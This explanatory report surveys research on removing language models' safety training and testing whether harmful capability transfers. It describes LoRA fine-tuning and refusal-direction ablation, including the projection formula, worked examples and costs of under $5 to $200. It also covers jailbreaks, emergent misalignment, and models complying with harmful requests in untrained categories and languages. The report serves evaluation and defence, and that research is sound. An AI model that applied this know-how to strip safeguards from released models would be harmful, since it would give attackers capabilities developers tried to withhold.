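# Whether a language model with its safety training removed applies its general abilities to harmful tasks it was not trained on

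## What safety training changes and how it is removed

Developers of public chat assistants use safety training to teach their language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a computer break-in. Anyone with a copy of a model's parameters can easily undo this training, either by training the model a little further or by editing the parameters directly. The changed model then answers most of the requests it used to refuse.

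It is much less obvious what the changed model can do. Whoever removed the refusals used a particular set of harmful requests, and an attacker may want something outside that set, such as a hacking task with many steps. The model might manage it with skills it already had, or it might fail until somebody trains it on hacking. Where a model's skills and refusals come from helps explain why these two cases are hard to tell apart.

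### How developers make a chat model

Pretraining is the first stage of training and takes most of the effort. The developer runs a very large amount of text through the model and adjusts its parameters (its internal numbers, also called weights) so that it gets slightly better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, was pretrained on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Predicting text about chemistry or computer networks requires some understanding of those subjects, so the model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If the text is a question, the model may answer it or write more questions, because some documents contain lists of questions.

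A model's tendency to answer prompts comes from later training, called post-training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a common sequence. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example responses to example prompts. In preference optimization, it trains on pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, and learns to favor the chosen one. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own responses, and a scoring rule rewards the good ones.

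Safety training mostly uses these same methods to teach refusals. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), for example, describes supervised fine-tuning on responses that reason about the company's refusal policy, followed by reinforcement learning on harmful and benign queries together. The benign queries matter because a model that learns only to refuse will refuse too much.

Safety training can be a small part of a model's training. The Allen Institute for AI published every stage of its Olmo 3 models, including the data, so outsiders can measure how much of it concerns safety. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days of base training and about 9 days of post-training. For the smaller reasoning model, about 90,000 of the 2.27 million supervised examples, or 4%, concern safety, as do about 12,000 of the 200,000 examples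 in the preference stage. The prompts for the reinforcement learning stage cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no safety category.

Even so, safety training has a large effect on behavior. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models on SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time and the finished Instruct model 3.9%. The base model's rate looks low for a model without post-training, probably partly because an answer counts as unsafe only if it gives substantive help, so rambling or useless answers count as safe. The unsafe rate was 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, rose with preference optimization, and came only partway back down with reinforcement learning.

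A language model gets much of its skill from pretraining, but post-training adds skill and also shapes its behavior. Meta's developers added tool use during post-training and saw strong gains in coding and reasoning at that stage. Someone who removes a model's refusals therefore wants to keep everything else post-training added, rather than return to the base model.

Some safety measures limit what a model knows rather than how it behaves. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the company filtered the models' pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biology. If such filtering works, the model lacks that knowledge, and removing its refusals will not supply it.

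### Open weights and helpful-only models

Most people use the best-known chat models through a company's servers, where the company can watch for misuse and cut off an account. But anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run them on their own machines and change them. (Olmo 3 is fully open, meaning that its data and training code are public as well.) OpenAI's card for gpt-oss, an open-weight family from August 2025, states that once the weights are out, a determined attacker can fine-tune them to get past the refusals, and OpenAI can neither add new protections nor revoke access.

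Fine-tuning here means training a finished model further on a comparatively small set of examples. Companies use it to adapt models to their own products, and attackers can use it to remove refusals.

Developers also remove refusals for testing. They call the result a helpful-only model, meaning one trained to answer every request. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made one from gpt-oss-120b through further reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe prompts. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests of several helpful-only snapshots alongside the safety-trained ones.

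When a model refuses a question, its response doesn't show whether it could have answered. The released gpt-oss model scored 0.0 on one set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to comply. That score reflects its refusals and doesn't measure how much biology it has learned.

*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* found that existing helpful-only models still don't fully comply with some requests, and that some show emergent misalignment, which is bad behavior that spreads well beyond what the training targeted. A low score from such a model could therefore be due to incomplete compliance, a side effect of the training, or a lack of skill.

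### Fine-tuning with a small adapter

Adjusting all the parameters of a large model takes a lot of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation. A language model consists largely of matrices, which are big tables of numbers. At each one, the model multiplies an incoming list of numbers x by a matrix W to get an output h = Wx. LoRA leaves W frozen and adds a second path beside it:

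h = Wx + BAx

The matrix A reduces x to a few numbers, and B expands them back to full size. The rank is how many numbers A produces. B starts as all zeros, so at first the extra path contributes nothing and the model behaves exactly as before. Training changes only A and B. Adding the product BA to W afterward gives an ordinary model of the original size.

The adapter contains far fewer numbers than the matrix it modifies. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the internal lists are 8,192 numbers long, so a square matrix between two of them has 8,192 × 8,192, or about 67.1 million, entries. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the adapter's size as its rank times the sum of the matrix's inputs and outputs. At rank 8, that is 8 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 131,072 numbers, about 0.2% as many as in the matrix.

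*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reports refusal rates of about 1% after fine-tuning that cost less than $200.

The adapter's small size is weak evidence that it released skills the model already had instead of teaching new ones, though that may be what happened. Hu and colleagues designed LoRA to teach models tasks, and it does so about as well as full training. On GLUE, a group of language-understanding tests, the model RoBERTa averaged 87.2 when they trained 0.3 million parameters with LoRA, against 86.4 when all 125 million were trained. Some of that performance presumably also came from abilities RoBERTa already had, but the parameter count doesn't show how much. The content of the training examples is a better guide than the adapter's size to whether the model learned a new skill.

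### Removing the refusal direction

The other main method needs no training run. As a model processes text, it keeps a running list of numbers for each token, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Researchers call it the residual stream. A list of 8,192 numbers is a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions, so one can speak of directions in that space. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared a model's average activity on harmful requests with its average on harmless ones. In each of 13 open chat models they found a direction whose removal largely switched off refusal, while adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. (Later work complicates the title. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.)

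To make the removal permanent, one edits every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that it can no longer write anything along that direction. Writing r for the direction, scaled to length 1, the edit is

W′ = W − r rᵀ W

This is a projection. The term rᵀW gives how much of W's output points along r, multiplying by r turns that amount back into a vector, and the subtraction removes that vector from the output.

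A two-dimensional example shows how the edit works. Let r = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose W outputs (2, 1) for some input. The component along r is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. If W outputs (4, −3) for another input, the component along r is already 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so the edit does not change it. The edit removes one dimension, which in this example confines every output of the edited matrix to a single line but in 8,192 dimensions would leave 8,191.

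The edit barely changed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's scores on general tests. Arditi and colleagues measured 79.9 before the edit and 79.8 after on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and 91.2 before and 90.8 after on grade-school mathematics. They estimated the computing cost for a model of that size at under $5. The method is also called abliteration or weight orthogonalization.

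The edit is algebraically similar to LoRA. If B = −r and A = rᵀW, then W′ = W + BA, which is W plus an adapter of rank 1. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed safety training with LoRA by training the adapter on harmful requests paired with answers that comply. The edit needs no harmful answers, because r comes from averages over requests and A is calculated from r and W.

If a model does well on an attack task after fine-tuning on harmful answers, the answers may have taught it something useful for the attack. That explanation is hard to defend if the model does equally well after the edit, which doesn't involve showing it any answers. Reinforcement learning of the kind OpenAI used falls between the two, because the model need not copy anyone's answers, but rewards over many attempts could still improve its own.

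Failure after refusal-vector ablation is harder to interpret than success, because the model may never have had the skill or the edit may have damaged it. In *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents*, Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale (2024) favored the edit because it changes the model little and needs little data. They proposed making it a standard step in risk testing, with separate tests for refusals and underlying abilities.

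### The question in three parts

"Does removing safety training unlock dangerous abilities?" runs together at least three questions, and an experiment usually answers only one or two of them.

1. Does willingness spread? After safety removal, does the model also comply with kinds of harmful request that the removal did not cover?
2. Does general ability survive? Is the changed model still as good at ordinary mathematics, coding and reasoning as it was before?
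3. Does that ability work on the harmful task itself? When the model attempts an attack that nobody trained it on, does it do it well?

The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that a model attempts to fulfil. It measures how widely the model is willing to help, but not its competence, which is how well it performs the tasks it attempts. A model can comply with every request and still be useless at most of the tasks. It can also keep its exam scores and still fail at an attack, because long practical tasks require abilities that exams don't test.

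When a model succeeds at the attack, there are two possible explanations. One is transfer, in which the model already had the ability and removing its safety training allowed it to use it. The other is task-specific training, in which the model gained the ability by training on examples of the harmful task or its field. Wallace and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between "anti-refusal training" and "domain-specific capability training". When they trained gpt-oss on biology using both, its scores on many biological tests rose substantially, which they attributed partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to new capability. Both explanations can therefore apply to the same model, and a higher score alone is not enough to tell them apart.

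Who could misuse a model after its weights are released depends on how much of its ability to do harmful tasks transfers from its general abilities. If most of it does, producing a dangerous version costs between $5 and $200, and the developer should assume that everything the model can do is available to everyone from the first day. The refusal rates that developers publish would then be a poor measure of the risk. Useful precautions would have to come earlier, in the choice of pretraining data or the decision whether to release the weights.

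Fewer people can carry out the attack if it needs task-specific training. Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker with technical expertise, a way to collect data from the harmful field, and a computing budget that could reach millions of dollars.

OpenAI tested for both before it released gpt-oss. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the version with extra training stayed below the company's "High" capability level in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to publish the weights. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish urged developers to run such tests before any release, arguing that a released model cannot be recalled if it later turns out to be dangerous.

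## How a test can tell transfer from task-specific training

To tell transfer from task-specific training, a researcher has to measure willingness and skill separately, then compare the changed model with versions that each differ from it in one way.

### Willingness times skill

The share of harmful tasks that a model completes is the product of two rates:

success rate = compliance rate × competence

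This holds by definition, since (attempted / all tasks) × (solved / attempted) = solved / all tasks.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a similar product into their test, a set of 313 forbidden questions with an automatic grader. (A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer what it would normally refuse, usually by rewording the prompt.) The grader is another language model. It decides whether an answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing the answer is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

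score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer with nothing specific or convincing in it. This works well for ranking jailbreaks, but a single score hides which of the two factors changed.

Some invented figures show why that matters:

| Version of the model | Tasks it attempts | Share it solves of those | Success rate |
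|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| After safety removal | 98% | 57% | 56% |
| After further training on the attack domain | 98% | 75% | 73.5% |

Safety removal raises success by about 53 percentage points, all because the model is more willing to attempt the tasks. Competence fell slightly, which lowered success by about 3 points from the 58.8% it would have reached if competence had stayed at 60%. Domain training then adds 17.6 points, all by raising competence, because the model was already attempting nearly everything. Three quarters of the total rise from 3% to 73.5% therefore came from the model no longer refusing, though someone who compared only the top and bottom rows might credit the whole rise to domain training.

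However, the number of points each cause adds depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the original model gets the domain training first and still refuses 95% of tasks. Its success rate rises only from 3% to 3.75%, so the training looks almost harmless even though the model is now much more skilled. A study should therefore report, for every version of the model, both the share of tasks it attempts and its success rate on those tasks.

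The 60% in the top row is the least reliable number in the table because it comes from the few tasks that the original model attempted. A model that refuses most tasks will tend to attempt the ones that look mild, which may also be easier.

Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, of which 100 look mild. The original model can solve 60% of the mild ones and 30% of the other 900. It attempts only 50 tasks, all mild, and solves 30, so its measured competence is 60%. After safety removal, it attempts all 100 mild tasks and 880 of the others, and solves 60 + 264 = 324 of the 980. Its measured competence falls to 33%, although it hasn't lost any ability.

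The same bias can hide learning. If the changed model solved 57% of those 980 tasks, as in the table, its real skill would have risen from 33% to 57%. The examples that removed its refusals may also have taught it how to do the tasks, but anyone comparing 60% with 57% would conclude that the examples had taught it nothing.

One remedy is to compare the two models only on tasks that both attempt, but this leaves few tasks. With 50 tasks and a true rate of 60%, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so a 3-point gap could easily be due to chance. This comparison also excludes the severe tasks, which matter most.

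In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) measured both willingness and competence. They asked three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight family of programming models, to rewrite safe Python code so that it contained a specified database flaw. The 14-billion-parameter model refused every time, so they could not measure its competence. The 7-billion model refused 73% of requests using code from one collection and 5% using code from another, and the 3-billion model almost never refused.

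Removing the refusal directions from each model's weights then cut refusals to zero or nearly zero at every size. The largest model now inserted the flaw in 88–97% of cases and the middle one in 89–90%, but the smallest did so in only 25–48%. Before and after the removal, the smallest model was limited by a lack of skill rather than by refusals. The two larger models succeeded without training on examples of the task, which is good evidence of transfer. It is a fairly easy kind of transfer, since the prompt included the code and described the change to make.

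To make sure the edit had not broken a model, Carleo and colleagues accepted an edited version only if it refused at most 5% of harmful prompts, still predicted harmless text about as well as before, and still wrote valid, plausible Python. In the experiment itself, more than 93% of the edited models' outputs were valid code at every model size.

### The comparisons a study needs

A single changed model can't show why it succeeds. The comparisons below each deal with a different alternative explanation.

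| Comparison | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The original model on the same tasks | The model was already doing this before anyone changed it |
| Safety removal alone, with no examples of the tested task | Success requires training on the task |
| Harmless fine-tuning on as many examples | Any further training would have had the same effect |
| Training on the harmful domain | Safety removal alone already gets everything out of the model that training could |
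| A helpful-only version | A low score comes from refusals that remain |
| Test tasks that appear in none of the training data | The model is repeating answers it has memorized |

The original model is a useful baseline for willingness but a poor one for skill, because it refuses harmful tasks. Harmless versions of those tasks can provide a baseline for skill. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 malicious tasks for agents, which are models that act through tools such as web search and email. Each task has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. For instance, a task about obtaining a forged passport is paired with one about reporting a lost passport to a consulate. Both involve searching, reading a page and sending a message, so a model's score on the harmless task estimates how well it could do the harmful one if it were willing.

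One model scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it did not refuse and 82% on the harmless set. This suggests that its ability carried over almost completely, although the harmful score again excludes refused tasks. Andriushchenko and colleagues also note that the tasks are fairly easy and use simulated tools. A harmless counterpart can't help much when the harmful task needs knowledge that no harmless task requires.

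The most important comparison for transfer uses a model that has only had its safety training removed. Editing the weights can do this without training the model on harmful answers, but almost any change to a model's weights may alter more than its refusals. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) calls models with reduced refusals "not perfect counterfactuals" for this reason. *Ablating Safety* (David and Gervais, 2026) included a control edit that removes a random direction instead of the refusal direction. If the random edit changes the scores just as much, the effect comes from disturbing the weights rather than from removing the refusal direction.

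*Ablating Safety* also has separate scores for attempting a task, doing it well and complying with clearly unsafe requests. Removing one direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but raised the score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, cites these results as an example of compliance without competence.

A model fine-tuned on harmless examples can serve as the placebo control for training. Training on several thousand examples about any subject may make a model better at following the test's answer format, or make it forget something. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) gives an example of the second problem. It compared versions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on correct and on incorrect material about the same subjects. The version trained on incorrect material scored about five to eight points lower on following instructions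 than the control trained on correct material. But the control had also become somewhat worse than the original model, so a comparison with the original alone would have overstated the effect of the incorrect material.

In the invented example, this arm fits best after safety removal, in place of the domain training. Suppose the model without refusals trains on ordinary office work, with as many examples as the domain training used, and its success rate on the attack tasks rises from 57% to 63%. Domain training raised it from 57% to 75%, a gain of 18 points. Six of those points would then come from further training of any kind, and the other 12 from training on the harmful domain.

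Neutral training data is hard to find, however. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) found that harmless examples alone can remove refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning can also make harmful answers less common. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained small models on grade-school mathematics. The share of harmful answers rose from 9.4% to 11.2% in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and fell from 27.0% to 8.5% in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. A study therefore has to measure compliance in the arm trained on harmless data too. If that training removes the refusals, the result is still useful, because the model stopped refusing without being trained on any harmful answers, so any success at an attack is easier to attribute to transfer.

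The subject of the harmless examples also matters because, as Wallace and colleagues note, training for ordinary abilities such as general science or cybersecurity can produce dangerous skill as a by-product. In a test of hacking, examples of defensive security work would be a poor control because they could themselves improve the model's hacking.

The gain from domain training indicates how much skill the model lacked. If the gain is small, the model may already have had most of what the examples could teach, or the training may have been poor. Poor training makes transfer look more complete than it is. In a brief trial on cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues found supervised fine-tuning and scaffolding (extra software around the model) minimally effective, and they relied mainly on reinforcement learning.

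A helpful-only version gives an estimate of skill that doesn't depend on an outside researcher's method of removing safety training. If it does well and the researcher's modified model does badly, the removal probably left some refusals in place or damaged the model. Most outside researchers don't have access to a helpful-only version, and they often use versions that hobbyists have published instead.

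David and Gervais tested four open-weight models, and published versions of them with reduced refusals, on 30 small security tasks in a closed test environment. The less restricted version of Google's Gemma 4 31B succeeded 14.0% of the time and the official version 0.7%. Neither version visibly refused anything, so the difference was one of competence. The gap also appeared on ordinary programming tasks, so it doesn't show that safety training had been suppressing a security skill in particular.

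Other model families didn't show the same pattern. The less restricted Qwen2.5-Coder did worse than the official model (2.0% against 5.3%), and the edited Llama 3.1 couldn't use the tools properly. Without the non-security tasks and the other families, the Gemma result would have looked like evidence for transfer. Any study that reports a gain on attacks ought to include non-security tasks, which are easy to add.

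Test tasks can overlap with the training data even when no one meant to reuse them. Young tested edited models on 972 harmful prompts from five collections, none knowingly used in the editing. A check showed that 44 of the prompts matched ones in the data set used for the edits, 36 exactly and 8 approximately, and he reported results with and without them. Public tests can also end up in training data later, so Andriushchenko and colleagues keep 30% of their tasks private.

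Checks for repeated wording do not detect repeated skills. A new hacking exercise may share no sentence with the training examples and still require the technique they teach. A test of transfer should therefore cover a field that is entirely absent from the data used to remove the safety training. New exercises within a field are enough to show that training in that field taught a general skill rather than a set of answers.

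Every arm also needs more than one run. Young repeated ten of his edits, changing only the random starting point, except that memory limits forced a smaller batch size in three of the repeats. The share of harmful prompts that the edited model still refused changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points, and in one case by 25.2. A difference of a few points between two arms that were each run once could therefore easily be chance.

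### Measuring lost ability: the jailbreak tax

Even with the right comparisons, harmful tasks are hard to use in these tests because few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon are any good, and the original model refuses them, so it provides no baseline. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by using harmless questions with known answers. They measured how well a model answered the questions, made it refuse them, overcame the refusal and measured again. Because they knew how well the model did at the start, any drop had to come from making it refuse or from overcoming the refusal.

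Nikolić and colleagues used three methods to make models treat certain questions as forbidden. The questions were 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions, 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems and a set of harder competition problems.

The simplest way to make the model refuse was to instruct it not to answer questions on the subject. This instruction went in the system prompt, the text an operator places before a conversation. With it, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 refused 99.6% of the grade-school problems.

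They also fine-tuned models on questions from the subject paired with refusals, which is closer to real safety training. Afterward, the 70-billion-parameter model refused 95.5% of the problems. The fine-tuning doesn't seem to have damaged the models' other abilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama trained to refuse mathematics scored 84.6% on social science and humanities questions, against 83.6% before.

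Nikolić and colleagues relied on Anthropic's own safety training for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights aren't public. They had another model reword mathematics problems as stories about crime or weapons, without changing the numbers or the answer. Claude refused 92.8% of these. The strange wording might itself have made the problems harder, so they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions. They kept a problem only if the model being tested solved its unicorn version, and used accuracy on the unicorn problems as the baseline.

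The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy on answered questions after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

In the invented example, competence fell from 60% to 57%, a tax of 3/60, or 5%. The measured taxes were sometimes far larger. The 70-billion-parameter Llama originally solved 93.9% of the grade-school problems. Under the jailbreak with the largest tax, 91%, it correctly solved only about 8% of the problems it answered. That jailbreak uses another language model to rewrite the prompt repeatedly until the target complies. The largest tax for Claude was 26%.

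Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced accuracy. The loss was not consistently larger on harder problems or smaller in larger Llama models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied newer models and found that the loss shrinks as models get stronger, from 33.1% to 7.7% of original accuracy across the Claude models they tested. Their study used jailbreak prompts and did not change the models' weights.

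The formula has the selection problem described above, because it compares the model's original accuracy on all the questions with its accuracy after the jailbreak on only the ones it answered. One jailbreak, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance, had a small tax but got the model to answer fewer than 20% of the biology questions in one experiment. If the questions it answered were easier than the rest, the true loss of accuracy was larger than the measured tax.

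Of the eight methods Nikolić and colleagues tried, fine-tuning is the most relevant to safety removal because it is the only one that changes the weights. They took Llama models that refused to answer questions on a subject and trained them on ordinary questions with correct answers. The models answered again and kept most of their original accuracy in both biology and mathematics. So the heavy losses in accuracy under some prompts came from the prompts themselves, and a model can stop refusing without losing much skill.

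This doesn't settle whether the skill transferred, because the training examples came from the forbidden subject itself. A model that had refused mathematics was retrained on mathematics problems with correct solutions. If learning to refuse had damaged its mathematics, the retraining could have repaired the damage, and the final score would look the same as if the skill had never been damaged. This is less of a concern because the model could do the mathematics before it learned to refuse, and an instruction in the prompt was enough to restore full accuracy in models that refused only because of another instruction. Still, a test of this kind is weak evidence that an attacker could get help with something the model may never have learned.

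A stricter version would train the model to refuse both biology and mathematics questions, remove the refusals by training it only on biology answers, and then test it on mathematics. If it answered and scored as well as before, the result could not be explained by mathematics training during the removal, because there was none. Researchers have done something similar with password-locked models, which show a skill only when the prompt contains a password.

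The fine-tuning arm also didn't include a model that refused because of its developer's own safety training. Claude was the only such model in the study, and Nikolić and colleagues could not fine-tune it. They suggest that developers give researchers access to versions without safety training, so that researchers could make the same measurement on tasks that are actually harmful.

### How scoring can mislead

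To measure both factors in the success rate, a person or program must decide which responses are refusals and which are good answers. The simplest method is to search for phrases such as "I can't help with that" and count everything else as success. Souly and colleagues compared this method with the judgments of five paid reviewers on 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overestimated how useful the answers were by 0.48 on average, while their own grader was off by 0.01.

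The scoring method can decide the result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored one type of jailbreak at 96.0% success with phrase matching and 2.7% with a language model that followed the StrongREJECT instructions. They read 50 of one model's responses and found that 31 only reworded the request. Phrase matching counts such responses as compliance because they contain no refusal, even though they are useless.

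Stricter graders don't always agree with each other either. Another jailbreak in the same study had a success rate of zero according to a trained classifier, but 37.3% according to the language model following instructions. Without human ratings of the individual answers, we can't tell which was more accurate.

Most of this evidence comes from jailbreak prompts. Vishnubhotla and colleagues instead fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on five harmless data sets, which is closer to removing safety training. They then asked each one 1,840 unsafe questions from four collections. They used one automatic judge to check whether the model had complied and another, Meta's Llama Guard 3, to check whether the answer was harmful.

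The compliance judge generally gave higher scores than the harmfulness judge, as one would expect if models sometimes answer dangerous questions safely. The two scores tracked each other better in the larger models. In the smallest, a Llama with 1 billion parameters, they often moved in opposite directions, with the model complying more as training went on while its answers became less harmful. A researcher using only one judge could therefore report that training had made the model safer or less safe, depending on the judge.

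Incoherent answers caused a worse problem. Two of the data sets called for answers of a single letter or word, and some models trained on them answered the unsafe questions in the same way. Llama Guard rated many of these replies as unsafe, which Vishnubhotla and colleagues attribute to a lack of capability rather than a lack of safety. A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters went from 6.8% harmful answers to 35.8% after training on multiple-choice science questions. Much of that increase is probably an artifact, since a reply of "C" to a request for dangerous advice provides no useful information.

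This error is a particular problem for research on safety removal because it can make a damaged model look dangerous. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, alongside safety scores. Text with very high perplexity is often incoherent. Young instead puts empty, repetitive or unreadable answers into a separate category before counting refusals and compliance, so the damage is visible in the results.

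The result also depends on which questions the test uses. After training on grade-school mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter Llama gave fewer harmful answers than the original model on one of the four question sets and more on another.

Judges also disagree about models deliberately edited to remove refusals. Among the responses from Young's edited models that were not refusals, one judge called 75.1% harmful and another 55.8%. Young had no human ratings to check either judge against.

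When testing for transfer, competence is the harder of the two to score. The StrongREJECT formula gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, but a fluent model can produce such answers even when they are wrong. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the pretraining data, used a modified grader that rates how correct an answer is. The top rating means that someone following the answer would almost certainly succeed. This comes much closer to measuring competence, but the grader needs enough knowledge of the subject to judge correctness, and Nikolić and colleagues doubt that language models always have it. Counting keywords doesn't solve the problem, since it can miss deliberately planted errors.

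Tasks whose results a program can check avoid much of this. In David and Gervais's security tests, fixed rules decided whether the agent had found the right flaw or produced the required evidence, and language models only reviewed a sample of the records afterward. Carleo and colleagues ran three flaw detectors on the rewritten code, and two people then examined everything any detector flagged. Their success rates could still be slightly too low, because nobody checked the code that all three detectors passed.

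## Refusal tests on kinds of request left out of the training

Researchers leave a whole category of harmful requests out of the training data and then test whether the model complies with them. For example, they might train a model to comply with requests for help with fraud and then ask it to write hate speech. If it does, its compliance has extended beyond the kinds of request it was trained on.

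Refusal tests are easy to run, since they require only a list of harmful requests and a way to recognize a refusal. But many studies train and test the model on the same categories of request, so their large effects are weaker evidence than they seem that the model also stops refusing other kinds of request.

### The first tests, in 2023

In 2023, Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 70B, then the most capable open-weight model, and tested it on 783 harmful questions in seven categories, including hate, misinformation and hacking. They wrote some of the questions themselves and had GPT-4 write ten similar ones for each. The original model refused 744 of the 783 questions (95%), while the fine-tuned model refused 5 (0.6%), with no more than two refusals in any category. Fine-tuning hardly changed the model's general ability. Its score rose from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU and from 0.82 to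 0.83 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday description.

They also used AdvBench, a common set of 520 harmful instructions, and the fine-tuned model again refused only 5. But they found AdvBench repetitive, with 24 slight variations on one question about bombs. It also lacks instructions on many large-scale risks, such as biological weapons.

These results show little about whether the loss of refusals spreads to untrained kinds of request, because the training data apparently covered the same seven categories. The exception is an eighth category, copyright, which Lermen and colleagues added only after the fine-tuning. Its 103 questions bring the total to 886. The model refused 1.9% of all 886, which must have been 17 refusals because no other whole number gives that rounded percentage. Five were in the other categories, which leaves 12 for copyright,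 or about 12% of its questions.

The model complied with roughly 88% of copyright requests, which were left out of the fine-tuning, but it refused them about 18 times as often as the other requests. If the original model refused both at the same rate, then the willingness to comply mostly, but not completely, extended to copyright requests.

The size of the effect depends on how often the original 70B model refused the copyright requests, but Lermen and colleagues give its refusals only for the other seven categories. They also describe the copyright requests as much less harmful and say that many only ask for information about copyrighted material, so the original model may have answered plenty of them. If it refused only 30%, for example, a fall to 12% would be a much smaller effect than a fall from 95%. Some of the 12 refusals may not reflect safety training, since a model asked for the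 full text of a newspaper article might decline simply because it doesn't have the text.

Even if the missing baseline were available, one category would be weak evidence. With 103 questions, the refusal rate on copyright can be estimated at between about 7% and 19%. But willingness to comply could spread to copyright unusually easily or with unusual difficulty, and we couldn't tell which by asking more copyright questions.

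Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran a better test in *Shadow Alignment*. They sorted harmful questions into 13 categories and left three out of the training: illegal activity, hate speech and malware. They fine-tuned eight chat models from five organizations on 100 examples from the other categories, then asked each model 200 questions from the three omitted ones. Before the fine-tuning, the models gave answers that broke the rules 0% to 25.5% of the time. Afterward, every model did so at least 98% of the time.

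For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the rate rose from 0% to 93% after fine-tuning on 50 examples, and to 99.5% with 100. Meta had used about 100,000 examples to train the model for safety. The fine-tuned model averaged 55.1 over six general tests, against 55.8 for the original.

Yang and colleagues also varied how many categories the 100 examples came from. Going from two categories to ten raised an automatic harmfulness score by only about 11%. This suggests that an attacker doesn't need training examples from many categories to get a model to comply with many kinds of harmful request.

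However, the categories were less separate than they sound. Yang and colleagues trained on physical harm, but their sample question for that category is about hacking into a city's water supply, which is close to malware, a category they left out. "Illegal activity" is so broad that it must overlap with fraud. Their result is much stronger evidence than a result from a single copyright category, but some of the spread was between closely related categories.

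The compliance also spread to other languages, although all the training examples were in English. Yang and colleagues translated the 200 questions and compared two models before and after the fine-tuning:

| Model and language | Original | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, Chinese | 19.5% | 98.5% |
| Llama 2 13B, French | 19.0% | 92.5% |
| Baichuan 2 13B, Chinese | 7.0% | 88.0% |
| Baichuan 2 13B, French | 17.5% | 97.0% |

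The original Llama gave no rule-breaking answers in English but gave them to nearly a fifth of the translated questions. Meta's safety training had carried over only partly to Chinese and French, while its removal carried over almost fully. This is also a small case of transfer, because a hundred English examples can't teach a model Chinese, so its understanding of the Chinese questions must have come from earlier training.

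Each training example was a single question and answer, but the model kept giving unsafe answers in longer conversations. Two people each continued conversations that had begun with an unsafe answer. The second answer was also unsafe in 28 of 30 conversations, and the rate of unsafe answers fell only slightly over the third and fourth.

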